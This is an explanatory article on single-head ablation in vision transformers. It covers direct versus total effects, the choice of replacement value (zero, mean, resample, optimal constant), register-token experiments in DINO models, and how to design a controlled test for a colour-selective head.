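# Single-head ablation in vision transformers: testing whether a head is specialised, and why the effects are often small

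## What is an attention head, and what does removing one mean?

A vision transformer is a neural network that handles an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model handles a sentence as a sequence of words. Information moves between patches only through attention heads, and a typical model has a hundred or more. Some heads seem to deal with a single property of the image. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for the short text descriptions that best matched the output of each of the later heads in one widely used model. One head matched phrases about colour, and others matched phrases about shapes, the number of objects, or letters. For some heads, the descriptions had no single theme.

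Single-head ablation tests whether a head that appears specialised really is. Researchers take a trained model, replace one head's output with something that carries no information about the current image, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and measure how much performance drops. Often it hardly drops at all. That result is hard to interpret, because the head may contribute nothing useful, or it may contribute something that the rest of the model also supplies. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know what a head adds to the computation and where that addition goes.

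### One image through the model

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer in three sizes. The smallest is called ViT-Base/16 when it uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, which also has 768 entries, though the match is a coincidence of this model size. The model then puts one more vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts out the same for every image. Finally, the model adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because nothing else would distinguish a patch in the corner from an identical patch in the middle. The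 result is a sequence of 197 tokens.

Twelve layers follow, each with two steps. The first is attention, in which tokens exchange information. The second is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that transforms each token on its own. Before each step, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales a token so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. The step works on this rescaled copy, and the model then adds the step's output to the original token. Interpretability researchers call each token's running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

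After the twelfth layer, a final layer normalisation and a linear classifier turn the class token into one score, or logit, per class. The classifier does not use the 196 patch tokens, so information about the image affects the logits only if it has reached the class token by then.

The attention step in each layer consists of 12 heads working in parallel, which makes 144 heads in the whole model. Each head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each token draws from each other token, and values are the content it draws. To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ and passes the 197 results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

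$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

These are the attention weights. The head averages the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the average by its own output matrix $W_O^h$, which turns 64 numbers back into 768. The head's output at token $i$ is therefore

$$o_i^h = W_O^h \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h$$

### Removing a term from a sum

Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the last part differently. They lay the twelve 64-number averages end to end and multiply the resulting 768 numbers by one large output matrix. The computation is the same. If one cuts the large matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, the product splits into twelve products that add up, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, spell out. The attention step is a sum over heads, and that is what gives the phrase "removing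 a head" an exact meaning. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, who ran early ablations of this kind on language models, put a switch in front of each term:

$$\mathrm{Attention}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h \, o_i^h, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

When all twelve switches are 1, this is the original model. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ removes head $h$'s output at all 197 tokens and leaves the other terms unchanged, with no retraining afterwards. Instead of zero, a researcher can substitute the head's average output over a dataset or its output on a different image.

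Removing one head from ViT-Base takes out four matrices of 768 by 64, which together hold roughly 197,000 weights, or about 0.2 percent of the model's 86 million parameters.

Every step in the network only adds to the residual stream so, leaving aside some constant bias terms, the class token after layer 12 is the sum of 157 vectors: its starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Gandelsman and colleagues use this decomposition and further split each head's output into the parts that come from each patch. The final layer normalisation complicates the decomposition because it divides by a number that depends on the whole sum. The usual fix is to hold that number at its value from the ordinary run. Each logit is then a sum of 157 contributions, so we can see how much each head added to it.

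Each head's contribution to the final sum can be written as a separate term, but the heads are not independent in a running model, because a head's output can also affect what later layers compute.

Switching off a head in layer 5 doesn't change the outputs of the other eleven heads in that layer, because they all read the same input at the same time. But it does change the input to the layer's MLP and to every later layer, since the tokens they receive lack the head's contribution. These later components receive the heads' outputs only as part of a normalised sum, which they pass through operations such as the softmax, where the effect of changing one term depends on which other terms are present. A head in layer 1 has 132 heads and 12 MLPs downstream of it, and even a head in layer 12 has one MLP.

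Whatever a head adds to a patch token can affect the prediction only if a later head carries it to the class token. A head in an early layer might be useful only for what it adds to patch tokens, for instance by marking edges. Such a head could be indispensable even though it contributes almost nothing to the 157-term sum.

### Direct effect and total effect

Because of this, researchers measure two quantities, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define in *The Hydra Effect* using terms from causal inference. They experimented on whole layers of a language model, but they note that the framework applies to any deterministic feedforward network.

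A plain ablation measures the total effect of a removal, which is the change in the output when we replace the component and let everything downstream recompute. The direct effect is the change when we replace the component but hold every other component at its value from the ordinary run, so the replacement can affect the output only through the direct path along the residual stream.

As an invented example, suppose only three components of a model matter for some image: head A in layer 10, head B in layer 11, and an MLP, C, in layer 12. We measure the logit margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. In the intact model, A contributes 2.0 to the margin, B contributes 1.0 and C contributes 0.5. Ablating A replaces its output with one that contributes nothing to the margin.

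| Situation | A | B | C | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | |
| A removed, B and C held fixed | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 (direct effect) |
| A removed, B and C recompute but make no use of A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 (total effect) |
| A removed, B needed A's output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 (total effect) |
| A removed, C makes up part of the loss | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 (total effect) |

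The direct effect is the same in all the ablated cases, while the total effect ranges from −0.5 to −3.0. Neither number gives the other. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a component takes away its own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it. McGrath and colleagues expected this too, and for most of the layers and prompts they tested they found the opposite. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate the gap for a single head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct answer, whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2. The difference comes from changes in later components, known as self-repair. (They quote the direct effect as the head's contribution, hence the positive sign. McGrath and colleagues subtract the intact score from the ablated one, so a loss comes out negative.)

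How much of an ablation's effect is direct also depends on the layer's depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, the total effects were large but the direct effects were close to zero. The effects of ablating very late layers were almost entirely direct. *Successor Heads* (2023) separates the same quantities for a language-model head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday, and reports that the direct effect was the largest.

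Both kinds of experiment may be labelled "ablation" in a results table, so they are easy to confuse. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in a ViT-B-16 version of CLIP with their averages, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 70.22 to 67.04 percent. The experiment left intact everything the MLPs pass to later attention layers, so it doesn't show that the model barely needs its MLPs. The paper lists this neglect of indirect effects among its limitations. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) follows up by tracing what individual neurons send through later attention heads, since the direct contributions of the MLP layers are close to constant from image to image.

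### Which models researchers test

The same architecture turns up in models trained for quite different purposes, and the purpose decides what "worse" means after an ablation.

Supervised classifiers are the simplest case. They are trained on labelled images and output one logit per class, so the experimenter can measure the loss of accuracy or the logit margin. The original ViT and the DeiT family are both supervised classifiers with nearly the same structure. The DeiT models were trained on ImageNet alone, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues needed much larger datasets to get the best results from ViT. The smallest DeiT has only three heads per layer, so each head is a larger share of its layer than in ViT-Base.

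CLIP pairs an image encoder, often a vision transformer, with a text encoder. Training moves the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a researcher encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each candidate class and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. The accuracy of this method is called zero-shot accuracy because no classifier has to be trained. Much of the work on specialised heads in vision uses CLIP because images and text share one vector space, which lets researchers compare a single head's direct contribution with a written description.

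Self-supervised encoders learn without labels or captions. Meta's DINOv2 learns by matching the outputs of two copies of a network that receive different crops of the same image. Meta's V-JEPA hides parts of a video clip and learns to predict their internal representation from the visible parts. Neither model produces class scores, so researchers usually train a small classifier on the frozen features and measure its accuracy with and without the head. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of classifier.

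The term "vision-language model" now usually means a model that answers questions about images in text, though some papers also use it for CLIP. In the usual design, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, a small connecting network converts them to the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. Both the encoder and the language model have attention heads. The encoder's heads gather information from image patches, as described above. The language model's heads read image tokens the encoder has already processed, and they usually come from a model first trained on text. If removing a language-model head ruins the system's ability to read street signs, that shows something about how the language model uses the encoder's output, but it doesn't locate a text-reading head in the encoder.

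### What an attention map leaves out

The case for a specialised head often begins with a map of its attention weights from the class token to the 196 patches, arranged in their 14 by 14 grid and laid over the image. If the highest weights fall on printed words in photo after photo, the head may be specialised for text. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head in their model gathers information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others draw mainly on nearby patches. They also observed that the model's attention falls on regions relevant to the class.

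An attention map displays only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ in the formula for a head's output, and leaves out the content that the value and output matrices extract from each token. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads can be separated from what it takes from them and how it writes this to the destination. Two heads could have identical maps centred on a red bird while one adds information about colour and the other about the bird's position.

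A bright square in an attention map may even mark a patch that adds almost nothing to the head's output. If the value vector at that patch is close to zero, its contribution is also close to zero, even when the attention weight is large. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) corrects for this in a language model by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. The correction takes little computation and removes one source of error, but it doesn't show what the vector represents or whether any later component uses it.

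It is harder to tell whether a model uses what an attention map shows, and the evidence against relying on maps for this comes mainly from models of text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies from 2019 onwards. In one, Jain and Wallace found attention patterns that were very different from the learned ones but led to the same predictions. In another, Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended words often changed little. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports a more direct test on a model that writes summaries. Some of the model's heads appeared to perform a recognisable task, but switching off any single head, including any of these, produced no statistically significant change in the quality score.

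At least one vision study has compared the effects of removing heads with their attention maps. *SHViT* (Yun and Ro, 2024) retrained the smallest DeiT with six heads per layer, then removed heads one at a time. In the early layers, the heads that mattered least tended to be those that gathered information from across the whole image, while the best-performing heads behaved more like local filters. Someone looking only at the maps could easily have guessed the reverse. The comparison covers very small models, and the tendency it found is not enough to predict a particular head's importance from its map. A map can suggest that a head is specialised, but testing this requires removing the head and checking what the model can no longer do.

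## What should replace the output of a removed head?

Setting a head's switch to 0 replaces its output with a vector of zeros. In a trained model, however, the head's output may never come close to zero, and the later layers have been trained to work with whatever the head usually adds. Researchers therefore use several other replacements, and the choice can determine whether a head appears vital or useless.

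It helps to split a head's output at token $i$ on image $x$ into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for heads in language models:

$$o_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the head's average output at that token over a reference set of images, and $\delta_i(x)$ is the departure from that average on this image. Only $\delta_i(x)$ carries information about the image. The common replacements treat the two parts differently:

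| Replacement | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the head adds nothing, not even its usual constant? |
| Mean | $\mu_i$ | What happens if the head adds the same thing for every image? |
| Resample | $o_i(x') = \mu_i + \delta_i(x')$ | What happens if the head's output belongs to a different image? |
| Matched noise | $\mu_i + \sigma_i \odot \varepsilon$ | What happens if the output has its usual average and spread but no meaningful pattern? |

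In the third row, $x'$ is another image picked at random. In the last row, $\sigma_i$ is a list of the standard deviations of each entry of the output, $\varepsilon$ is a list of standard normal random numbers, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

These replacements also change the head's output by different amounts. The variance, $V$, is the average squared length of $\delta_i(x)$. Mean ablation moves the output by an average squared distance of $V$. Resampling and matched noise move it by $2V$, because they remove one random departure from the mean and add another. Zeroing moves it by $\lVert \mu_i \rVert^2 + V$, which can be far larger than either if the head has a large average output. Heads differ in both $\lVert \mu_i \rVert^2$ and $V$, so a fair ranking of heads would also need a common scale, or dose, for the size of each intervention.

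### A head that hardly varies

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs using a single score, where a positive score means "cat". The score is the sum of one head's output, the output of the rest of the model, and a fixed bias of −10 that offsets the head's usual output.

| Image | Rest of model | Head | Intact score | Score with head at zero | Score with head at its mean (10.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
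| Cat 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 1.6 | −8.5 | 1.5 |
| Cat 2 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.7 | −9.2 | 0.8 |
| Dog 1 | −1.2 | 10.0 | −1.2 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| Dog 2 | −0.6 | 10.0 | −0.6 | −10.6 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy | | | 100% | 50% | 100% |

If we replace the head's output with zero, the model labels every image a dog and does no better than chance. It makes no mistakes if we use the head's mean output instead. Resampling is also harmless, because swapping one head value for another changes a score by at most 0.2.

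Zeroing the head does show that the model needs the 10 that the head adds. But you could delete the head and add 10 to the bias instead, and the head does nothing to distinguish cats from dogs. Zeroing is therefore the wrong test of whether a head specialises in some property of images.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this argument to Neel Nanda and reports a case of nearly constant heads in a small model of numerical sequences. Replacing the first layer's heads with their means over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs do not depend much on the input, which seems fair even though the error doubled.

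### Which average, and which other image

The effect of mean ablation depends on the images used to compute the mean. If a researcher averages over photographs of birds, $\mu_i$ includes whatever the head adds for birds in general, and mean ablation leaves that in place. The test could therefore show no effect for a head that separates birds from vehicles.

The average can also run over all tokens together or over each token position separately. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, took separate averages in a language model with prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the "average" there was that prompt's own value, and they pooled the later positions to avoid this. A vision transformer with a fixed image size always has the same number of tokens, so it doesn't have this problem. However, separate averages preserve anything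 the head adds purely because of a patch's position.

The mean may also be a vector the head never produces. For example, if a head writes one vector for red objects and the opposite vector for blue ones, its mean lies halfway between them, near zero. That mean is a neutral value if the later layers respond linearly, but Li and Janson point out that in a strongly nonlinear model the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

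Resampling avoids this, since every replacement is an output the head produced for another input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) resampled in language models by shifting the stored outputs along a batch of 25 inputs, so that each input received the output for another. But the replacement carries false information. If a head's output for a photograph of a bird is replaced with its output for a photograph of a truck, the drop in accuracy combines the loss of the bird information with the harm done by the truck information.

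### Register tokens in DINOv2 and DINOv3

The clearest evidence from vision models that zeroing can mislead concerns tokens rather than heads. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies register tokens, extra learned tokens that, like the class token, belong to no image patch. Large self-supervised models tend to store information about the whole image in some of their patch tokens, which spoils those tokens for tasks that need local detail. Registers provide a separate place to store that information.

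The study covered DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and its successor DINOv3, which also has four. Each came in a small version with 21 million parameters and a base version with 86 million. The experimenters overwrote all four registers after every layer in one of four ways:

- with zeros
- with the average register values at that layer, computed from 5,000 ImageNet images
- with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance
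- with the registers of other images in the batch, shuffled afresh at each layer

They left the models' weights untouched and measured what the final features were still good for. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000. For correspondence, they matched patches between two altered views of the same picture. For segmentation, they trained a linear classifier to label each patch with one of 21 classes. The small models gave these results, in percent:

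| Registers | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: correspondence | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: correspondence | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

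DINOv3 classified images just as well with the registers of unrelated images, although the zeroing result alone would suggest that it can hardly classify images without its registers. The base version of DINOv3 showed the same pattern. Zeroing lowered classification from 73.3 to 36.8 percent, while each of the other three replacements gave 73.4 percent. On a fourth task, finding another view of the same image in a collection, zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 lowered its score by only 0.6 points.

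Two controls make the result more convincing. Replacing the class token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1 percent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes and the same result as zeroing it. Mean replacement can therefore destroy performance when a token carries information about the particular image. Zeroing four random patch tokens in the small models lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so zeroing is not equally harmful for every token.

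Parodi and colleagues attribute the damage to a distribution shift, in which the zeros push later layers into states they don't normally encounter. To check this, they measured how much each replacement changed the attention patterns. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 after zeroing and 0.001 after mean replacement. It started at zero in the first layer and grew with depth, as we would expect if an unusual input disrupted each layer in turn.

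The explanation may need some qualification for DINOv3. The paper argues that the milder replacements did change the model's internal state, and the DINOv2 figures support this. The cosine similarity between a patch's features before and after the replacement was about 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. For DINOv3 it was 0.998 or higher, so the direction of the features barely changed. The registers in DINOv3 may have much the same effect on the patches for every image, like the nearly constant head but on a larger scale.

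The register experiments also bear on whether a head is specialised. None of the three tasks tested with the other replacements needed the image-specific contents of the registers, even though a classifier could recover an image's class from a single register. This undercuts the interpretation suggested by earlier tests, in which the experimenters zeroed registers one at a time and trained classifiers on each register's contents, that different registers had different jobs. The tasks used frozen features, and the experimenters leave open whether the contents would matter after fine-tuning.

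### From tokens to heads

Overwriting a token after every layer erases the whole residual stream at that position, whereas ablating a head removes only one term from each token. The 36.6-point drop in DINOv3 therefore can't be used to estimate the damage from zeroing a head, which probably causes much less distortion for most heads.

If zeroing a head hurts performance a lot and replacing its output with the mean doesn't hurt it at all, the model needs the head's constant output and not its information about the image. If both hurt performance a lot, it is the drop from mean replacement that supports a claim about image content.

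Some researchers still prefer to replace the output with zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* did so because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another, and it treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the head when the alternative is complete removal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which tried to cut a language model down to the parts needed for one task, found zeroing too aggressive because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. A method that separates heads more sharply isn't necessarily more accurate, because zeroing may be separating heads with large average outputs from heads with small ones.

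### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson make the question more precise by asking how well the model could do with no information from the component. They call a replacement total ablation if it does not depend on the current input, which includes zero, mean, resample and matched-noise ablation. These methods can all harm performance by deleting information that later layers would have used, and they can also insert false or contradictory information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

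Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 50 percent, for a log loss of about 0.69. If we instead insert the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. That second loss comes from the misleading value we inserted, so only the first measures how much the missing information mattered.

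Optimal ablation replaces the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x; a)$ is its output when the component has the fixed value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

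No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the head's output with $a^*$. Any replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of those constants' losses, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared distance, $a^*$ is exactly the head's mean output, and the method is the same as mean ablation.

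The choice of replacement made a large difference when Li and Janson removed each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of the language model GPT-2 small in turn. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". The average loss was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11 percent of the loss with zeros, 18 percent of the loss with resampling and 33 percent of the loss with the mean, so on this account most of what the standard methods measured was spoofing.

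These ratios come from one task with very uniform sentences. A constant fitted to such sentences can preserve a lot of what they share. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object have less in common, so a constant would preserve less. I expect the gap to be smaller for such photographs, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The inequality implies that if zeroing a head's output barely changes the model's output, replacing it with the optimal constant will change the model's output no more. Off-distribution damage can therefore explain a suspiciously large effect, but not a small one. The guarantee applies to the average loss on the inputs tested, not to accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's scores change.

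Li and Janson also consider training a model with dropout, which randomly switches off components. Later layers would then learn to interpret zero as a missing component, so zero ablation would be a fair test. But dropout also trains the model to spread the same work over many components, which makes each one look less important.

### Should later layers recompute?

After choosing a replacement, the researcher must decide whether to measure its direct or total effect. Measuring the direct effect takes much less computation, because a single pass over the images gives the terms in the final sum for all 144 heads of ViT-Base. Measuring the total effect requires a separate pass for each head.

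Direct and total effects can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose that an edge-marking head in layer 3 has a direct effect of 0 on the logit margin and a total effect of −1.2, while a head in layer 11 has a direct effect of −1.5 that self-repair reduces to a total effect of −0.4. The layer 11 head ranks first by direct effect but second by total effect. A claim that the model needs a head must rest on the total effect, which is measured by letting the later layers recompute. The direct effect is a better measure of what the head itself contributes to the prediction.

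The choice also affects how much the replacement matters. When only the final sum changes, later layers don't receive the zeros, so the zeros can't set off a cascade like the one seen with the registers. Removing a large constant can still shift the logits, as it did in the cat and dog example.

An intermediate option is to keep the attention weights fixed during ablation. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) ran each input twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and reusing them on the second while ablating heads. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, although the content at those positions could change. The results were similar to those of ordinary zeroing.

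A more selective technique, path patching, changes what a head sends to one chosen component and leaves its other connections alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this can show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary replacement of A gives the same result in both cases.

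### Does the choice change which heads look important?

In language models, the choice of replacement affects which components appear important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeros, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect reference because the altered sentence still shares most of its content with the original. Still, zeroing the heads of GPT-2 small would give a noticeably different ranking.

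Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity when they damaged the input instead of a head. Using the same model and the same kind of sentence, they either added random noise to the repeated name or swapped it for the other name. They then restored one head at a time to its value from the undamaged run, to see which heads brought back the right answer. With the same measure of success, they found different sets of heads depending on whether they used noise or swapping. With noise, one head that earlier work had found helpful appeared harmful.

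The attention patterns may explain this. On intact sentences, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, on average. Under noise, they attended almost equally to the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping preserved the normal pattern with the names' roles exchanged. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, and they raise the same concern about ablations in general.

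Heimersheim and Nanda, drawing on experience and not a new experiment, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer values from a second, carefully chosen input, because the choice of input determines what the test can detect. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country reveals components that depend on the person, but not components that only encode that the answer is a country. For a photograph of a car, the equivalent would be to use the head's output from the same photograph with the car repainted, which tests for colour and leaves most other properties unchanged.

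There appears to be no published comparison of these replacements for whole heads in vision transformers. The nearest is for individual neurons inside attention heads. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tested zero, mean and resample ablation, along with a new method, in both language models and vision transformers. No method did the least damage in every case, and resampling usually did the most. That fits Li and Janson's account of spoofing. It is also consistent with the finding that shuffling registers is harmless, since shuffling can only mislead a model that uses the image-specific part.

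Studies of vision heads use different replacements. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) sets head outputs to zero, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) replaces them with their mean over its evaluation images, and *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) edits the attention weights instead of the output. Because of these differences, a two-point accuracy drop in one paper is not the same finding as a two-point drop in another. Parodi and colleagues recommend running mean replacement or shuffling alongside zeroing as standard practice. For a ViT-Base, this adds 144 runs, one per head, and requires no retraining.

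## What result would show that a head carries a particular feature?

When a head's output is replaced with something suitable, a loss of accuracy shows that the model uses the image information in that output, but not what the information is about. If a model gets worse at naming colours without a certain head, the head may carry colour, or it may carry something the model needs for every task. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to measure more than one feature and remove more than one head.

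Brain researchers face the same problem when they disturb a small area of the brain with magnetic pulses and look for a change in what a volunteer can do. A change doesn't show that the area performs the function being tested, because the pulses may also have reached a connected area or disturbed attention in general. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* (Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2021) spells out the usual reasoning, which is that stimulating an area that performs a function should change performance on a task that needs it, so a change in performance means the area performs the function. Head ablation is more precise, since it changes exactly one component. But the loss can still come from later layers that depended on the head, and removing a head that helps with everything would also produce a colour deficit.

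### A test for a colour head

Suppose the candidate is head 5 in layer 9 of a CLIP image encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, and that its output matches colour words. The model picks an object's colour from sentences such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and its shape from "a car" and "a bus". The test has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate on one set of images, and don't use those images again.
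2. Build new pairs of images that differ only in colour, such as the same car in red and in blue, and other pairs that differ only in shape.
3. Remove the head on the new images, using its mean over a reference set in which all the colours and shapes are equally common.
4. Measure how often the model still names the colour correctly, and how often the shape.
5. Do the same for other heads in layer 9.

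Any easily computed measure can be used to choose which head to test, but it can't replace removing the head. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) gives an example from several versions of a model for linked data tables. In one version, removing a single head out of eight raised the loss by about 0.032, while most heads in the other versions had effects close to zero. This difference couldn't be predicted from how much training had changed each head's weights, because the change was spread almost equally over the heads in every version.

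The pairs in step 2 need the most care. The two versions should be equally bright, because if the red cars are also darker than the blue ones, a head that tracks brightness will look like a colour head. The objects should also come in many colours, because a banana's shape is enough to predict that it is yellow. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar problem in a study of two language models, where some heads appeared to identify which meaning of an ambiguous word applied. When the experimenters changed the word's position or part of speech, the heads in the smaller model performed much worse than those in the larger one. The paper suggests that the smaller model's heads may perform simpler functions that happen to help with the task. The experimenters ran the ablations only on the original sentences, and a full test would repeat them on the altered ones.

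In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) built a large set of controlled images to separate content from style. Each test image had 99 counterparts that showed the same scene in a different artistic style, and 99 that showed a different scene in the same style. A similar grid, with colours in place of styles, would be a good way to test the colour head.

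The other heads in step 5 show how large an effect is normal at that depth. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in Mamba-2, a language model whose layers have heads but no ordinary attention. Some heads responded similarly to two kinds of marker token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random sets of heads, matched for number and depth, reached 0.82 to 0.86. Ablation separated the groups of heads, which this similarity did not do. The paper also compared the ablation results with a baseline of 30 random sets of matching size.

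In a layer of 12 heads, the experimenter can remove each of the candidate's eleven fellow heads in turn instead of testing a sample. Even then, a candidate that is no different from the other heads has a 1 in 12 chance of showing the largest colour loss. Adding the heads of a neighbouring layer to the comparison lowers this chance to 1 in 24, or about 4 percent.

### Invented results for four heads

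Let $L_c(h)$ be the number of percentage points of colour accuracy the model loses without head $h$, and $L_s(h)$ the same for shape. A simple score for colour selectivity is

$$S(h) = \big[L_c(h) - L_s(h)\big] - \operatorname{mean}_{h'}\big[L_c(h') - L_s(h')\big]$$

where the mean runs over the comparison heads $h'$. Subtracting it removes any tendency for colour to suffer more than shape whichever head goes missing. In this invented example, the intact model names 90.0 percent of colours and 88.0 percent of shapes correctly:

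| Head removed | Colour accuracy | Shape accuracy | $L_c$ | $L_s$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 78.0 | 87.7 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| General-purpose head | 80.0 | 77.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | −0.6 |
| Redundant head | 89.7 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Idle head | 89.8 | 87.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average comparison head | 89.6 | 87.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The specialist and the general-purpose head would look much the same without the shape column. Even with it, removing a single head can't distinguish the redundant head, which carries colour information that other heads also supply, from the idle head, which contributes nothing. To tell them apart, an experiment must remove the suspected duplicates together.

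A small effect may also come from a task that is too easy. Hobot and colleagues point out that an easy task can fail to reveal a disturbance, and this applies to head ablation too. If the model tells red cars from blue ones by a huge margin, it can lose a good deal of colour information and still answer correctly, so telling red from orange would be a better test.

The conclusion also depends on the control feature. The specialist's row supports the claim that the head carries colour rather than shape, but only a texture task could show whether removing the head also ruins texture recognition. If it did, the head would be one for surface appearance.

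### Why two opposite deficits are stronger than one

The specialist's row has another possible explanation. Both tasks may depend on the overall quality of the image representation, with naming colours more sensitive to a drop in that quality. Removing any moderately useful head would then lower the quality slightly, enough to hurt colour but not shape.

To rule this out, the experimenter looks for a second head with the opposite effect. If removing head A leaves colour at 78.0 percent and shape at 87.7, as in the table, removing head B might leave colour at 89.5 and shape at 79.0. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In the textbook case, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

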